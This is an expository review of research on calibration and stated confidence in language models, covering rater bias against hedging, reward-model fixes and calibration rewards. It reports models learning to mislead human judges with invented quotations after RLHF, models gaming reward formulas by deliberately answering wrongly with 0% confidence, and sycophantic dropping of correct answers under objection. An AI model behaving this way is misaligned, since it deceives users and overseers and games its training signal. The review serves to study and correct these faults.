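In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave models a hidden instruction to reply either cautiously and with uncertainty or authoritatively and persuasively. One group of crowdworkers marked the errors in each reply, a separate group scored its overall quality from 1 to 5, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error. The crowdworkers tended to miss factual errors, and missed more in assertive text. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious replies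 than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. The cautious replies tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Hosking and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive a reply seemed and how highly raters scored it. This looks like a preference for emphatic replies, which Zhou and colleagues did not find, but the two results are probably compatible. The cautious replies scored worst and the authoritative ones scored only slightly better than ordinary ones, so much of the correlation may come from the low scores of the cautious replies. A reply can also sound authoritative without claiming to be certain.

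In the same study, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score more than any other fault raters could mark, and much more than factual errors did. An "I don't know" should rank above a wrong answer, but these raters may often have ranked it lower. The tasks were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, where a refusal is rarely appropriate, so raters might be more forgiving of abstention on hard factual questions.

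### What readers do with a plain statement

Raters' preference for plain statements matters more because readers take such statements as confident, so a model that never mentions its confidence seems confident about everything. Zhou and colleagues tested how readers respond to different phrasings with a trivia game about the capitals of little-known countries, in which an imaginary AI offered help. They showed 25 people only the opening of each reply, such as "I think it's...", and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. People relied on both emphatic openings and plain ones, such as "The answer is...", nearly 90% of the time. After a hedge, they looked the answer up about 90% of the time.

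In a longer version, new groups of 25 played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether Marvin had been right. Players earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. When Marvin was emphatic only about right answers and hedged only on wrong ones, players made the correct decision 97% of the time.

For another group, Marvin was emphatic about five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and perfectly calibrated after that. These players decided correctly 76% of the time in the early rounds and only 86% in the later ones. They also began to rely on some hedged answers, although every hedged answer was wrong. In a third group, Marvin hedged on five right answers early on. Those players decided correctly 66% of the time at first, but 98% once Marvin was calibrated. Players soon recovered from the excessive hedging,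 but early overconfidence still affected their decisions 30 rounds later.

The groups were small, all the participants lived in the United States, and the researchers dropped the worst-scoring fifth to exclude people who weren't trying. They also chose the questions so that players could rely only on Marvin's wording. Readers who know something about the subject would probably rely less on tone.

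### The bias inside reward models

A reward model can exaggerate raters' preferences. Zhou and colleagues gave the one trained on their four datasets a question about a country's capital and varied the wording of the reply. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. If these are Bradley–Terry scores, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged wording means the model predicts that a rater would choose the plain reply about 360 times for every time they chose the hedged one. The raters whose choices it was trained on had picked hedged texts only 9% less often. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the texts the raters compared also differed in content, but the reward model clearly penalized hedging much more than those raters did.

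*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that four reward models favoured jargon and vague statements more often than human judges did. Training may therefore replace honest hedges with vague statements such as "Results vary by region", which express no doubt and commit the model to very little.

Newer reward models still have the bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one from 2023 and the model that led a standard leaderboard. They put either "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" or "The answer is" before the same answer. All five models scored a direct wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one, the reverse of what a developer would want. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it out from wrong answers by 22.6% on average.

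Their repair changes the reward model's internal state. They average the states produced by hedged answers, subtract the average for direct answers, and treat the difference as the direction in which the model represents hedging. They then remove that component before the model computes its score, so that hedging itself no longer affects the reward. After the repair, the reward models preferred direct wording when they had ranked the answers correctly and hedged wording when they had ranked them wrongly. Their average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The method needs little data and no new human labels.

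Deleting directions can also remove useful information. When each answer was instead labelled "low", "medium" or "high" confidence, deleting the corresponding directions raised the correlation between the preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Deleting only half of the component along each direction left the second model's correlation unchanged. Developers would therefore need some answers of known correctness to choose how much to delete. The study did not train a chat model on the repaired scores.

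### Repairing the reward

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained chat models in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, but first they tested whether reward models favor answers that state high confidence. They took pairs of answers that raters had already compared and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each, drawing the number at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this line, reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher number, whether raters had chosen or rejected that answer.

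Their two fixes both modify PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. The researchers take each pair of answers that raters compared and make a high-confidence and a low-confidence version of each answer. They then train the reward model to score the high-confidence version higher for the chosen answer and the low-confidence version higher for the rejected one. This reuses the raters' existing choices, so it needs no new labels.

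PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how the training uses its scores. The program removes the stated confidence from the output, obtains a reward r0 for the answer alone, and then computes

r = r0 + 2(r0 − average)(s − 0.5),

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average is a running average of recent rewards. Suppose the average is 0.4. An answer worth 1 earns 1.48 if the model states 90% confidence and 0.52 if it states 10%. An answer worth −0.2 earns −0.68 at 90% and 0.28 at 10%. If the model doesn't state its confidence, s defaults to 0.5 and the reward doesn't change.

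The table shows ECE and accuracy for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, answering without working through the problem first.

| Test | Ordinary PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 0.07, 91.1% | 0.03, 89.8% | 0.03, 90.6% |
| Common sense | 0.17, 76.4% | 0.12, 77.1% | 0.05, 77.0% |
| Professional knowledge | 0.41, 50.5% | 0.38, 50.2% | 0.33, 48.0% |
| Common misconceptions | 0.43, 46.5% | 0.40, 47.0% | 0.35, 44.6% |
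| Counting objects | 0.51, 49.1% | 0.48, 50.5% | 0.44, 50.9% |
| School mathematics | 0.88, 11.0% | 0.84, 11.9% | 0.80, 10.5% |

Averaged over the six tests, ECE fell from 0.41 to 0.37 with PPO-M and to 0.33 with PPO-C, while accuracy stayed at about 54%. When the model could reason step by step, PPO-M lowered ECE on school mathematics by 6.4 points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points, compared with the same training on the unrepaired reward model. Scores on two tests of general conversation barely changed. The repair was clearly needed, because adding prompts that asked for a confidence score while keeping the unrepaired reward model raised ECE on common sense from 0.17 to 0.22.

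But the corrected models' stated confidence was not much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC averaged 0.55 after ordinary PPO, 0.56 after PPO-M and 0.54 after PPO-C, where 0.5 is chance. Most of the gain in ECE probably came from the models stating lower confidence on all their answers. They were still very overconfident on hard tests such as school mathematics.

The PPO-C formula also isn't a proper scoring rule, because the reward is linear in s. If the model expects an answer to score above the average, stating 100% maximises its expected reward, and if it expects a score below the average, stating 0% does. The reward never favours an honest 60% over both extremes. PPO-M has much the same flaw. If raters chose 60% of the answers of some type, the retrained reward model should score high confidence above low for all of them, and a chat model that maximised this reward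 would state high confidence every time. Training in these experiments evidently stopped well short of that point, since a model that stated only 0% or 100%, and separated right from wrong so poorly, could not have reached an ECE of 0.05. Longer training might undo some of the gain.

### What the repair assumes

Both corrections assume that the reward model ranks answers correctly but scores confidence wrongly. PPO-M treats the chosen answer as deserving confidence, even when both answers are wrong. The researchers reduced this problem by keeping only pairs with a wide gap in score, in which the chosen answer is more likely to be good and the rejected one bad.

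PPO-C depends on the reward model even more. It treats an answer as good when its score is above a running average across different prompts. But a reward model learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, and adding 5 points to every answer to one prompt would leave those comparisons unchanged. A score of 1 on a chemistry question therefore may not mean the same as a score of 1 on a poem. A correct answer to a hard question could score below the average, and PPO-C would then train the model to express low confidence in it.

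Both methods also work on a number that the model gives when asked. DeVilling (2025) points out in *The Polite Liar* that a model can report 70% confidence in 50 answers, get 35 right and be perfectly calibrated, while phrasing every answer as "The answer is X". The trivia players would have relied on nearly all of those answers.

The assumption that the reward model recognises good answers is weakest when a wrong answer is persuasive. If raters like a wrong answer enough for it to score 1 in the example above, the PPO-C reward is 1.48 for stating it with 90% confidence and 0.52 with 10%. The formula then trains the model to be most confident in the errors that raters can't detect.

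### Raters misled by persuasive answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that RLHF produces such errors. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They paid 35 people with experience of reading and answering questions to judge the answers, and 10 computing and engineering students to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes per answer or ten per program, and did not know which outputs came from before RLHF and which from after.

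After RLHF, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, though correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted also rose. It went from 41% to 65% on the story task with a reward model built for that task, from 47% to 70% with a general reward model, and from 30% to 48% on the programming task. On the stories, more people were also 100% sure of a wrong answer. The trained model argued more consistently and invented quotations and statistics that looked convincing. Its incorrect programs were harder to read but passed the few simple tests that people wrote.

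Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in this experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code had cut the stories so short that, by their estimate, the model couldn't have worked out the right answer to about 86–88% of the questions. The reward model wasn't given the stories, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good. They repeated the training in one of the three settings with the whole story and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% with no sign that the model was exploiting the reward. They didn't repeat the human part of the study or retrain the programming model, though they found that the code had also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

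The correction greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF trains models to mislead people, at least when a model can find the right answer and the reward model can check it. The human results still stand in a narrower case, where the model doesn't have the information and the judge can't tell. Chandna and colleagues consider that setup unrealistic, but a chat model is in much the same situation when it faces a question beyond its knowledge and the rater has a few minutes and no source to consult. Models most need to express doubt on such questions.

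### Training that rewards agreement

Raters may also reward agreement with the user, which can lead a model to sound sure of a wrong answer the user suggested. Fein and colleagues took questions on which each of five reward models normally picked the right answer and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then preferred the user's answer 24% to 63% of the time. The method that had removed much of the bias against hedging didn't work here, because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. Shapira and colleagues propose adding a penalty for agreement to the reward, just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic than it was at the start.

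Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested whether rewarding a model for agreeing with wrong answers damages its calibration. Sahoo used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that came with a planted wrong answer. The model earned +1 for agreeing with that answer, −1 for contradicting it, +0.2 for hedging, and up to 0.5 more for words that expressed certainty. On 1,000 exam questions, ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.103. The rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so despite the paper's title, the experiment found no clear damage to calibration.

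The result doesn't show that agreement training is harmless. The training was short, and the model had already corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts beforehand, so the training may have changed the model very little. Sahoo also measured confidence from token probabilities, not from the wording of the answers. The training rewarded words that sound certain, so a change would most likely appear in the wording.

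A model's tendency to agree causes a more practical problem when a user asks whether it is sure. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, followed 13 versions of open models from pre-training to release. Every pre-trained model was already influenced by a claim in the prompt, and more so when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable person. But the pre-trained models largely kept their answers when told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every version with further training dropped its answer more often than its pre-trained version did, at every level of certainty.

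When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the trained models gave up answers they had been confident in about as often as answers they had been unsure of. A well-calibrated model would give up its most confident answers least often. Users therefore learn little about whether one of these models' answers is right by objecting and seeing if the model changes it.

### Instructing raters, training them and filtering their choices

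Keeping the bias out of the labels would be simpler. Zhou and colleagues suggest warning raters about it, training them, adding more examples of well-used hedges to the data, and filtering the results. They tested none of these remedies, but other experiments give some idea of how well they would work.

Instructions alone seem to be a weak correction for raters' dislike of hedging. Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers a specific question about each type of error, including factual errors, but the crowdworkers still missed errors when the text was assertive. The researchers also showed raters replies that belonged to a different prompt. The instructions told raters to judge factual accuracy in absolute terms, so the mismatch should have made no difference, yet raters marked these replies as less accurate. Raters seem to have found more things wrong with a reply once they had decided it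 was bad. A written rule against penalising hedges would have to overcome the same habit.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) includes a more precise instruction, which tells the judge to assess whether a text's confidence matches its correctness. A mistaken answer that says exactly where it might be wrong earns a better mark than one that hedges without saying what is in doubt. This describes the right behaviour well, but a judge can apply it only by knowing whether the answer is correct, and raters are least reliable at this when the answer is assertive. (AI judges have a similar weakness for confident text.)

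The evidence on training raters is also discouraging, though thinner. Wen and colleagues screened their judges, gave them practice examples and paid them up to twice as much for a correct judgement on the stories. The judges spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF than on earlier ones, but their error rate still rose. OpenAI carefully instructed and tested WebGPT's contractors, whose comparisons form one of the four datasets in which hedged texts lost. Zhou and colleagues report a single figure for all four, so it's unclear whether this care helped. Hosking and colleagues think that precise instructions, many examples and knowledgeable raters could partly reduce the problem. DeVilling argues that raters should learn to penalise unjustified claims, but offers no data.

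Other proposals would change how ratings are collected. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends realistic time limits, pay that doesn't penalize careful work, and an "unsure" button for raters who can't judge. The button might keep some guesses out of the data, but it wouldn't catch raters who are confident and wrong. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that comparing two answers favours the assertive one and that rating them separately preserves more nuance. Hosking and colleagues had raters score each reply separately, though they displayed replies in pairs, and assertive replies still scored higher.

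Filtering needs no new labels, but it can overcorrect. According to Fein and colleagues, the developers of several recent reward models curated their data to remove the well-known preference for long answers. Some of those models now penalise length so heavily that they score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A developer who discarded comparisons until hedged and plain answers won equally often would risk a similar overcorrection, because hedged answers are more often wrong and raters were right to reject some of them. The developer would have to check which hedged answers were correct to know how often they should win.

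## Training on answer keys and known outcomes

A program that checks answers against an answer key marks "Sydney" wrong as the capital of Australia, however confidently the model states it. This avoids the raters' bias and most of their cost, because one key can be used to mark any number of attempts. But the program only marks each answer right or wrong, while the model has to learn a percentage. A single result can't show whether 70% was the right confidence. Researchers have dealt with this by averaging many results into a target percentage, or by training with a proper scoring rule, which in effect does the averaging during training.

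### Measured accuracy as the target

*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) trained GPT-3 to state confidences based on its average accuracy on similar questions. A program generated questions for 21 arithmetic tasks, such as adding, rounding and naming a prime number below 208, and divided each task into sub-tasks by the number of digits and the format. GPT-3 answered 100 questions from each sub-task, and its accuracy on them became the target confidence for all 100 answers. If it got 32 of 100 subtractions right, the training examples paired every one of those answers, right or wrong, with "32%". The fine-tuning trained GPT-3 only to state its confidence, not to change its answers.

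"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" trained GPT-3 to state its confidence, using about 10,000 addition and subtraction examples. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better). Stating one fixed percentage scored 0.341, and GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 0.374. The model was still underconfident, because GPT-3 found these questions much easier than the training ones, with a median accuracy of 65% against 21%. On multiplication and division, the trained model did no better than the fixed percentage, with Brier scores of 0.155 and 0.153 respectively.

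This method's weakness is that the target depends on the type of question and not on the particular answer. Lin and colleagues point out that "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low target because GPT-3 fails at most two-digit multiplications. Types are also hard to define outside arithmetic, since there is no obvious way to sort trivia questions into groups of equal difficulty. The researchers thought reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule would be more principled and flexible, but supervised fine-tuning was easier to run through OpenAI's public interface.

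### A reward for the answer and its confidence

Reinforcement learning does away with the types. The model writes an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1, a program checks the answer, and the reward depends on both. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. It gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the Brier score:

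- a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)²
- a wrong answer earns −c²

At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 30%, a right answer earns 0.51 and a wrong one loses 0.09.

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p)c² = p² − (c − p)².

The last term is zero when c = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. It then earns p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If its chance of being right is 30%, a model earns 0.09 on average by stating 30% and loses 0.27 on average by stating 90%.

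RLCR's formula rewards a model less for improving on the questions it is least likely to get right. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Under a reward for correctness alone, both improvements would add 0.10.

### When a wrong answer pays

A developer who wanted better calibration might double the Brier penalty. The best c would still be p, but the expected reward would become p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p, which is negative when p is between 0 and 1/2. An honest attempt with a 30% chance of being right would then score −0.12 on average. The model could do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence, which would score 0.

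The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, causes the same problem. It gives ln(c) for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. The table shows what an honest model earns on average when developers combine each penalty with 1 point for a right answer.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Brier (RLCR) | Doubled Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
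| 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Wherever a figure is negative, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns more.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, showed that models do learn to exploit this. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on four sets of questions under different rewards. In one set, the model answered from supplied passages, but the researchers had removed two passages at random, so some questions lacked the information needed. Its accuracy on that set was as follows.

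| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Doubled Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model gave about a sixth fewer right answers on easy questions and less than half as many on hard ones, as the formula predicts. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, correctness-only training reached 39% to 53% accuracy, depending on difficulty, but the doubled penalty and the logarithmic reward both reduced accuracy to almost zero. The Brier score without the point for a right answer reduced accuracy to almost zero on all four sets.

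Some of the trained models answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence to questions that they could often have answered, which a user might mistake for honesty. The doubled penalty did little harm on the other two sets, including hard mathematics problems that the model got right only about a third of the time. Tan and colleagues leave for future work the question of exactly when models start to exploit the reward.

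They also worked out which rewards are safe in theory. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer at confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. They require three things of these functions:

1. Higher confidence raises f and lowers g.
2. The expected reward is highest when c equals p.
3. The expected reward of an honest model rises with p, so that better answers always pay.

They prove that a reward meets these requirements, allowing for ties, if f′(c)/(1 − c) equals −g′(c)/c at every c, neither ratio is negative, and f is at least as large as g at zero confidence. The equation balances what the model gains from a little more confidence when it is right against what it loses when it is wrong. The condition at zero confidence rules out deliberate errors. RLCR just meets this condition, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. With the doubled penalty, a right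 answer earns −1 and a wrong one 0, so the condition fails. A developer can therefore weight the Brier penalty as heavily as the point for correctness but no more.

A reward can meet all the conditions and still train a model poorly. The model trained with one such reward, a mixture of the Brier and logarithmic scores that they designed, got only 23% to 33% of the difficult mathematics problems right.

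### What a wrong answer should cost

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace language models' guessing to the tests developers use to compare them. Most of these tests give no credit for "I don't know", and the researchers prove that abstaining is then never the best choice, however uncertain the model is about the answer.

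Developers choose training data and methods partly by these scores, so the marking affects how models are trained as well as how they are ranked. A method that makes a model abstain when it is unsure will lower its accuracy, even if it removes many more errors than right answers. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly everything and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower. Of ten evaluations that Kalai and colleagues took from popular leaderboards, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little.

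Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a threshold t and marking a right answer 1, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). Answering then raises the model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. Penalising wrong answers is an old idea in human exams, but they add that the question should state the marking, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

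They tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. As a safeguard, each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary marking, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5, so a developer judging by accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised all four models' scores, from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini and from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5.

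Telling the models how they would be marked helped even without the safeguard. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the question didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing. Stating the penalty clearly does not make up for a poor estimate of p. In ordinary use, people also rarely tell a model how serious a mistake would be, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge.

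This kind of marking is closely related to RLCR. Suppose a developer draws a random threshold for each question and treats a model that states 60% as answering if the threshold is below 60% and abstaining otherwise. If the thresholds have density 2(1 − t), which favors low ones, the average mark at confidence c is 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is exactly the RLCR reward. Tan and colleagues prove that any such mixture of thresholds gives a safe reward. Correctness-only training is the extreme case in which the threshold is always zero. Putting more weight on high thresholds penalizes overconfidence more heavily, and in their experiments models trained this way generally stated lower confidence.

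### What training on correctness alone does

Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with correctness-only training on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They gave the model eight paragraphs per question, including both relevant paragraphs in a third of cases, only one in another third, and neither in the rest, so the model needed to recognise when it lacked evidence. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 of these questions and also tested it on six datasets not used in training, covering trivia, mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science.

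| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

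After correctness-only training, the model's error rate, ECE and Brier score on HotpotQA were all 37%, and its AUROC was 0.50. A model gets these figures when it states 100% confidence in every answer. The error rate, ECE and Brier score also matched on the other six datasets, at 46%.

Isha Puri, who co-led the work, said in MIT's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* that ordinary reinforcement learning "actively hurts" calibration. This held on datasets the model had not trained on, where ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46 while accuracy hardly changed. On HotpotQA, the training dataset, ECE fell, but only because the model got many more answers right. Lee and Lee (2026) found the same pattern in *RL-ARC* when they trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.32 on mathematics and rose from 0.34 to 0.48 on other subjects. A developer who checked calibration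 only on the training subject would have seen an improvement in both experiments.

It's less clear why the stated percentage should rise. A reward for correctness alone doesn't depend on stated confidence, so it gives the model no reason to state 100% instead of 60%. Damani and colleagues note that the model usually commits to an answer while it reasons, which inflates the probability of the answer tokens. Training may strengthen this tendency to commit, because it reinforces the whole text that led to a right answer, including its confident tone, and never reinforces a text that ends in doubt without an answer. The effect on token probabilities is better understood, since Ma and colleagues proved that this kind of reward favours putting all the probability on a single answer.

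### How far the calibration carries over

RLCR lowered ECE on HotpotQA to 0.03 and reduced accuracy by less than a point. It did slightly better than the separate confidence model, which works much like the one Kapoor and colleagues trained and requires running a second model of the same size. On the six other datasets, RLCR had the highest AUROC and the lowest ECE, but that ECE was 0.21, which is still poor.

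The model also remained inconsistent. Only one answer can be right, so the confidence a model gives to different answers should add up to no more than 100%. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each HotpotQA question, the totals were close to 100%. On unfamiliar datasets, the totals often exceeded 100% because the model gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave a similar result. ECE on mathematics was 0.26 after correctness-only training and 0.10 after RLCR, with accuracy at about 73% for both. The separate confidence model matched RLCR's ECE and was better at ranking answers, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. Damani and colleagues also trained the model on 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty, written by another model, before RLCR. This improved calibration on every subject, but accuracy on the untrained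 subjects was 43.8%, against 50.9% with RLCR alone. They suggest that the worked examples made the model forget some of its knowledge.

RLCR models write an analysis of their uncertainty before they state a confidence, so the gains could have come from the analysis rather than the reward. To check, the researchers removed the analysis from the RLCR model, which raised ECE on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09, and added it to the correctness-only model, which lowered ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward. Leaving out the analysis also cut output length by more than half, which might be worth the loss in calibration for a developer who pays per token.

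An RLCR model's stated confidence can also improve its answers. Sampling several answers and weighting each one's vote by its confidence produced the right answer more often than a simple majority vote. The weighting doesn't require an answer key when the model is in use.

### Other ways to train on the same verdicts

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic score without an added point for correctness, one of the rewards that destroyed accuracy in the experiments by Tan and colleagues. The method avoids this by having the model write its answer first, then treating that answer as fixed and rewarding only the confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10. The model therefore can't raise its reward by changing its answer. In the main test, on trivia, accuracy was 63.1% before and after training, while ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and AUROC rose from 0.59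 to 0.86. PPO-M and PPO-C, the fixes for RLHF that Leng and colleagues proposed, had ECEs of 0.33 and 0.36 on the same questions.

The drawback is that this training can't improve the answers. A developer would have to alternate it with ordinary training, and the right confidence changes whenever the model gets better at answering. RLCR adjusts the answers and the confidence together.

*ConfTuner*, by Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), doesn't use reinforcement learning. When the model is about to state its confidence, it assigns a probability to each percentage from 0 to 100. The loss is the average of the Brier scores these percentages would get, weighted by their probabilities. If the answer is wrong and the model puts a probability of 0.6 on "90" and 0.4 on "50", the loss is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.586. Fine-tuning reduces this by moving probability to lower numbers. Over many answers,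 the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number nearest to its true chance of being right. The method of Lin and colleagues has the same aim, but *ConfTuner* uses the verdict on each answer, so nobody has to group questions into types. Models trained on percentages also ranked their answers better than models trained with the alternative methods when asked for "high", "medium" or "low" instead.

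RL-ARC extends RLCR by training the model to give a confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. If the answer is right, the reward falls when the two confidences differ, and if the answer is wrong, it falls further the higher the confidence in the reasoning. Lee and Lee report that RL-ARC loses less accuracy than RLCR, compared with correctness-only training. On mathematics, a Llama model that had already learned to reason reached 59.5% accuracy with correctness-only training, 52.1% with RLCR and 56.7% with RL-ARC. The seven-point loss under RLCR is much larger than any Damani and colleagues reported, which suggests that the loss depends on the model.

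With the extra penalties, the RL-ARC reward is no longer a proper scoring rule. If both penalties have a weight of 1 and the answer has a 50% chance of being right, expected reward is highest when the model states 40% confidence in the answer and 20% in the reasoning. With any positive weights, the stated confidence that maximizes reward is lower than the true chance of being right. This may be part of why RL-ARC does well on unfamiliar subjects, where models trained with RLCR are still overconfident. On a subject where the model was already well calibrated, the same penalties would make it underconfident.

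The table compares ECE before and after training for the four methods.

| Method | Model and training questions | ECE on the same kind of question | ECE on other datasets (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Qwen 2.5 7B, HotpotQA | 0.53 → 0.03 | 0.40 → 0.21 |
| Rewarding Doubt | Llama 3 8B, trivia | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.37 → 0.20 |
| ConfTuner | Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 |
| RL-ARC | Qwen 2.5 7B, mathematics | 0.54 → 0.18 | 0.49 → 0.16 |

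The models and the other datasets differ from row to row, so the figures don't show which method is best. Results also vary more across datasets and models than the averages show. Rewarding Doubt cut ECE on medical exam questions from 0.45 to 0.11 but left it at about 0.29 on common-sense questions, although AUROC improved on both. ConfTuner reduced Llama's ECE on trivia to 0.04, but a Qwen model trained the same way was still at 0.35. All four studies used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, far smaller than the ones most people use.

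### Outcomes that arrive later

A model can be trained on questions whose answers aren't known yet. For example, it can predict whether a central bank will cut interest rates next month, then be scored after the bank decides. Tan and colleagues mention event forecasting as one use for stated confidence, and cite work by Turtel and colleagues (2025) on reinforcement learning from outcomes. This approach is appealing because the outcome supplies the label, so no expert has to know the answer in advance, and there are always new questions to ask.

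The mathematics of RLCR applies to forecasting without change. Damani and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't distinguish between uncertainty from the model's ignorance and uncertainty in the event itself. Suppose a model predicts that each of 100 events will happen, and each has a 70% chance, so about 70 predictions come true. Under correctness-only training, the model's average reward is 0.70 per question whether it states 70% or 100% confidence. Under RLCR, the average is 0.49 at 70% confidence and 0.40 at 100%.

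Calibration matters more in forecasting than in mathematics, because many future events stay uncertain even for a model good enough to be sure of a sum. Forecasts are also harder to train on than trivia, because the developer has to wait for the outcome or use events that have already happened. With past events, the model's training text must end before the outcome became known. Otherwise the model will recall some of the results, and training will teach it to be as confident when forecasting as when remembering.

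Outcomes are also correlated. A sudden war could upset hundreds of forecasts about oil prices, shipping and elections at once. A few hundred independent labels are enough to detect overconfidence of 10 percentage points, but the same number of forecasts about a single month might contain much less information. A model trained on a calm year could look well calibrated but be far too confident in the next crisis.

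Records of past decisions can supply outcomes without a wait. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on hospital records of patients with one of four abdominal diseases. The model starts with the patient's symptoms and history, and can request test results one at a time. At each step it names the most likely disease and gives a confidence from 0 to 10. A program compares the guess with the recorded diagnosis and applies the same logarithmic reward as Rewarding Doubt. Because every guess is scored, the model can learn how much lower its confidence should be before the blood tests than after them.

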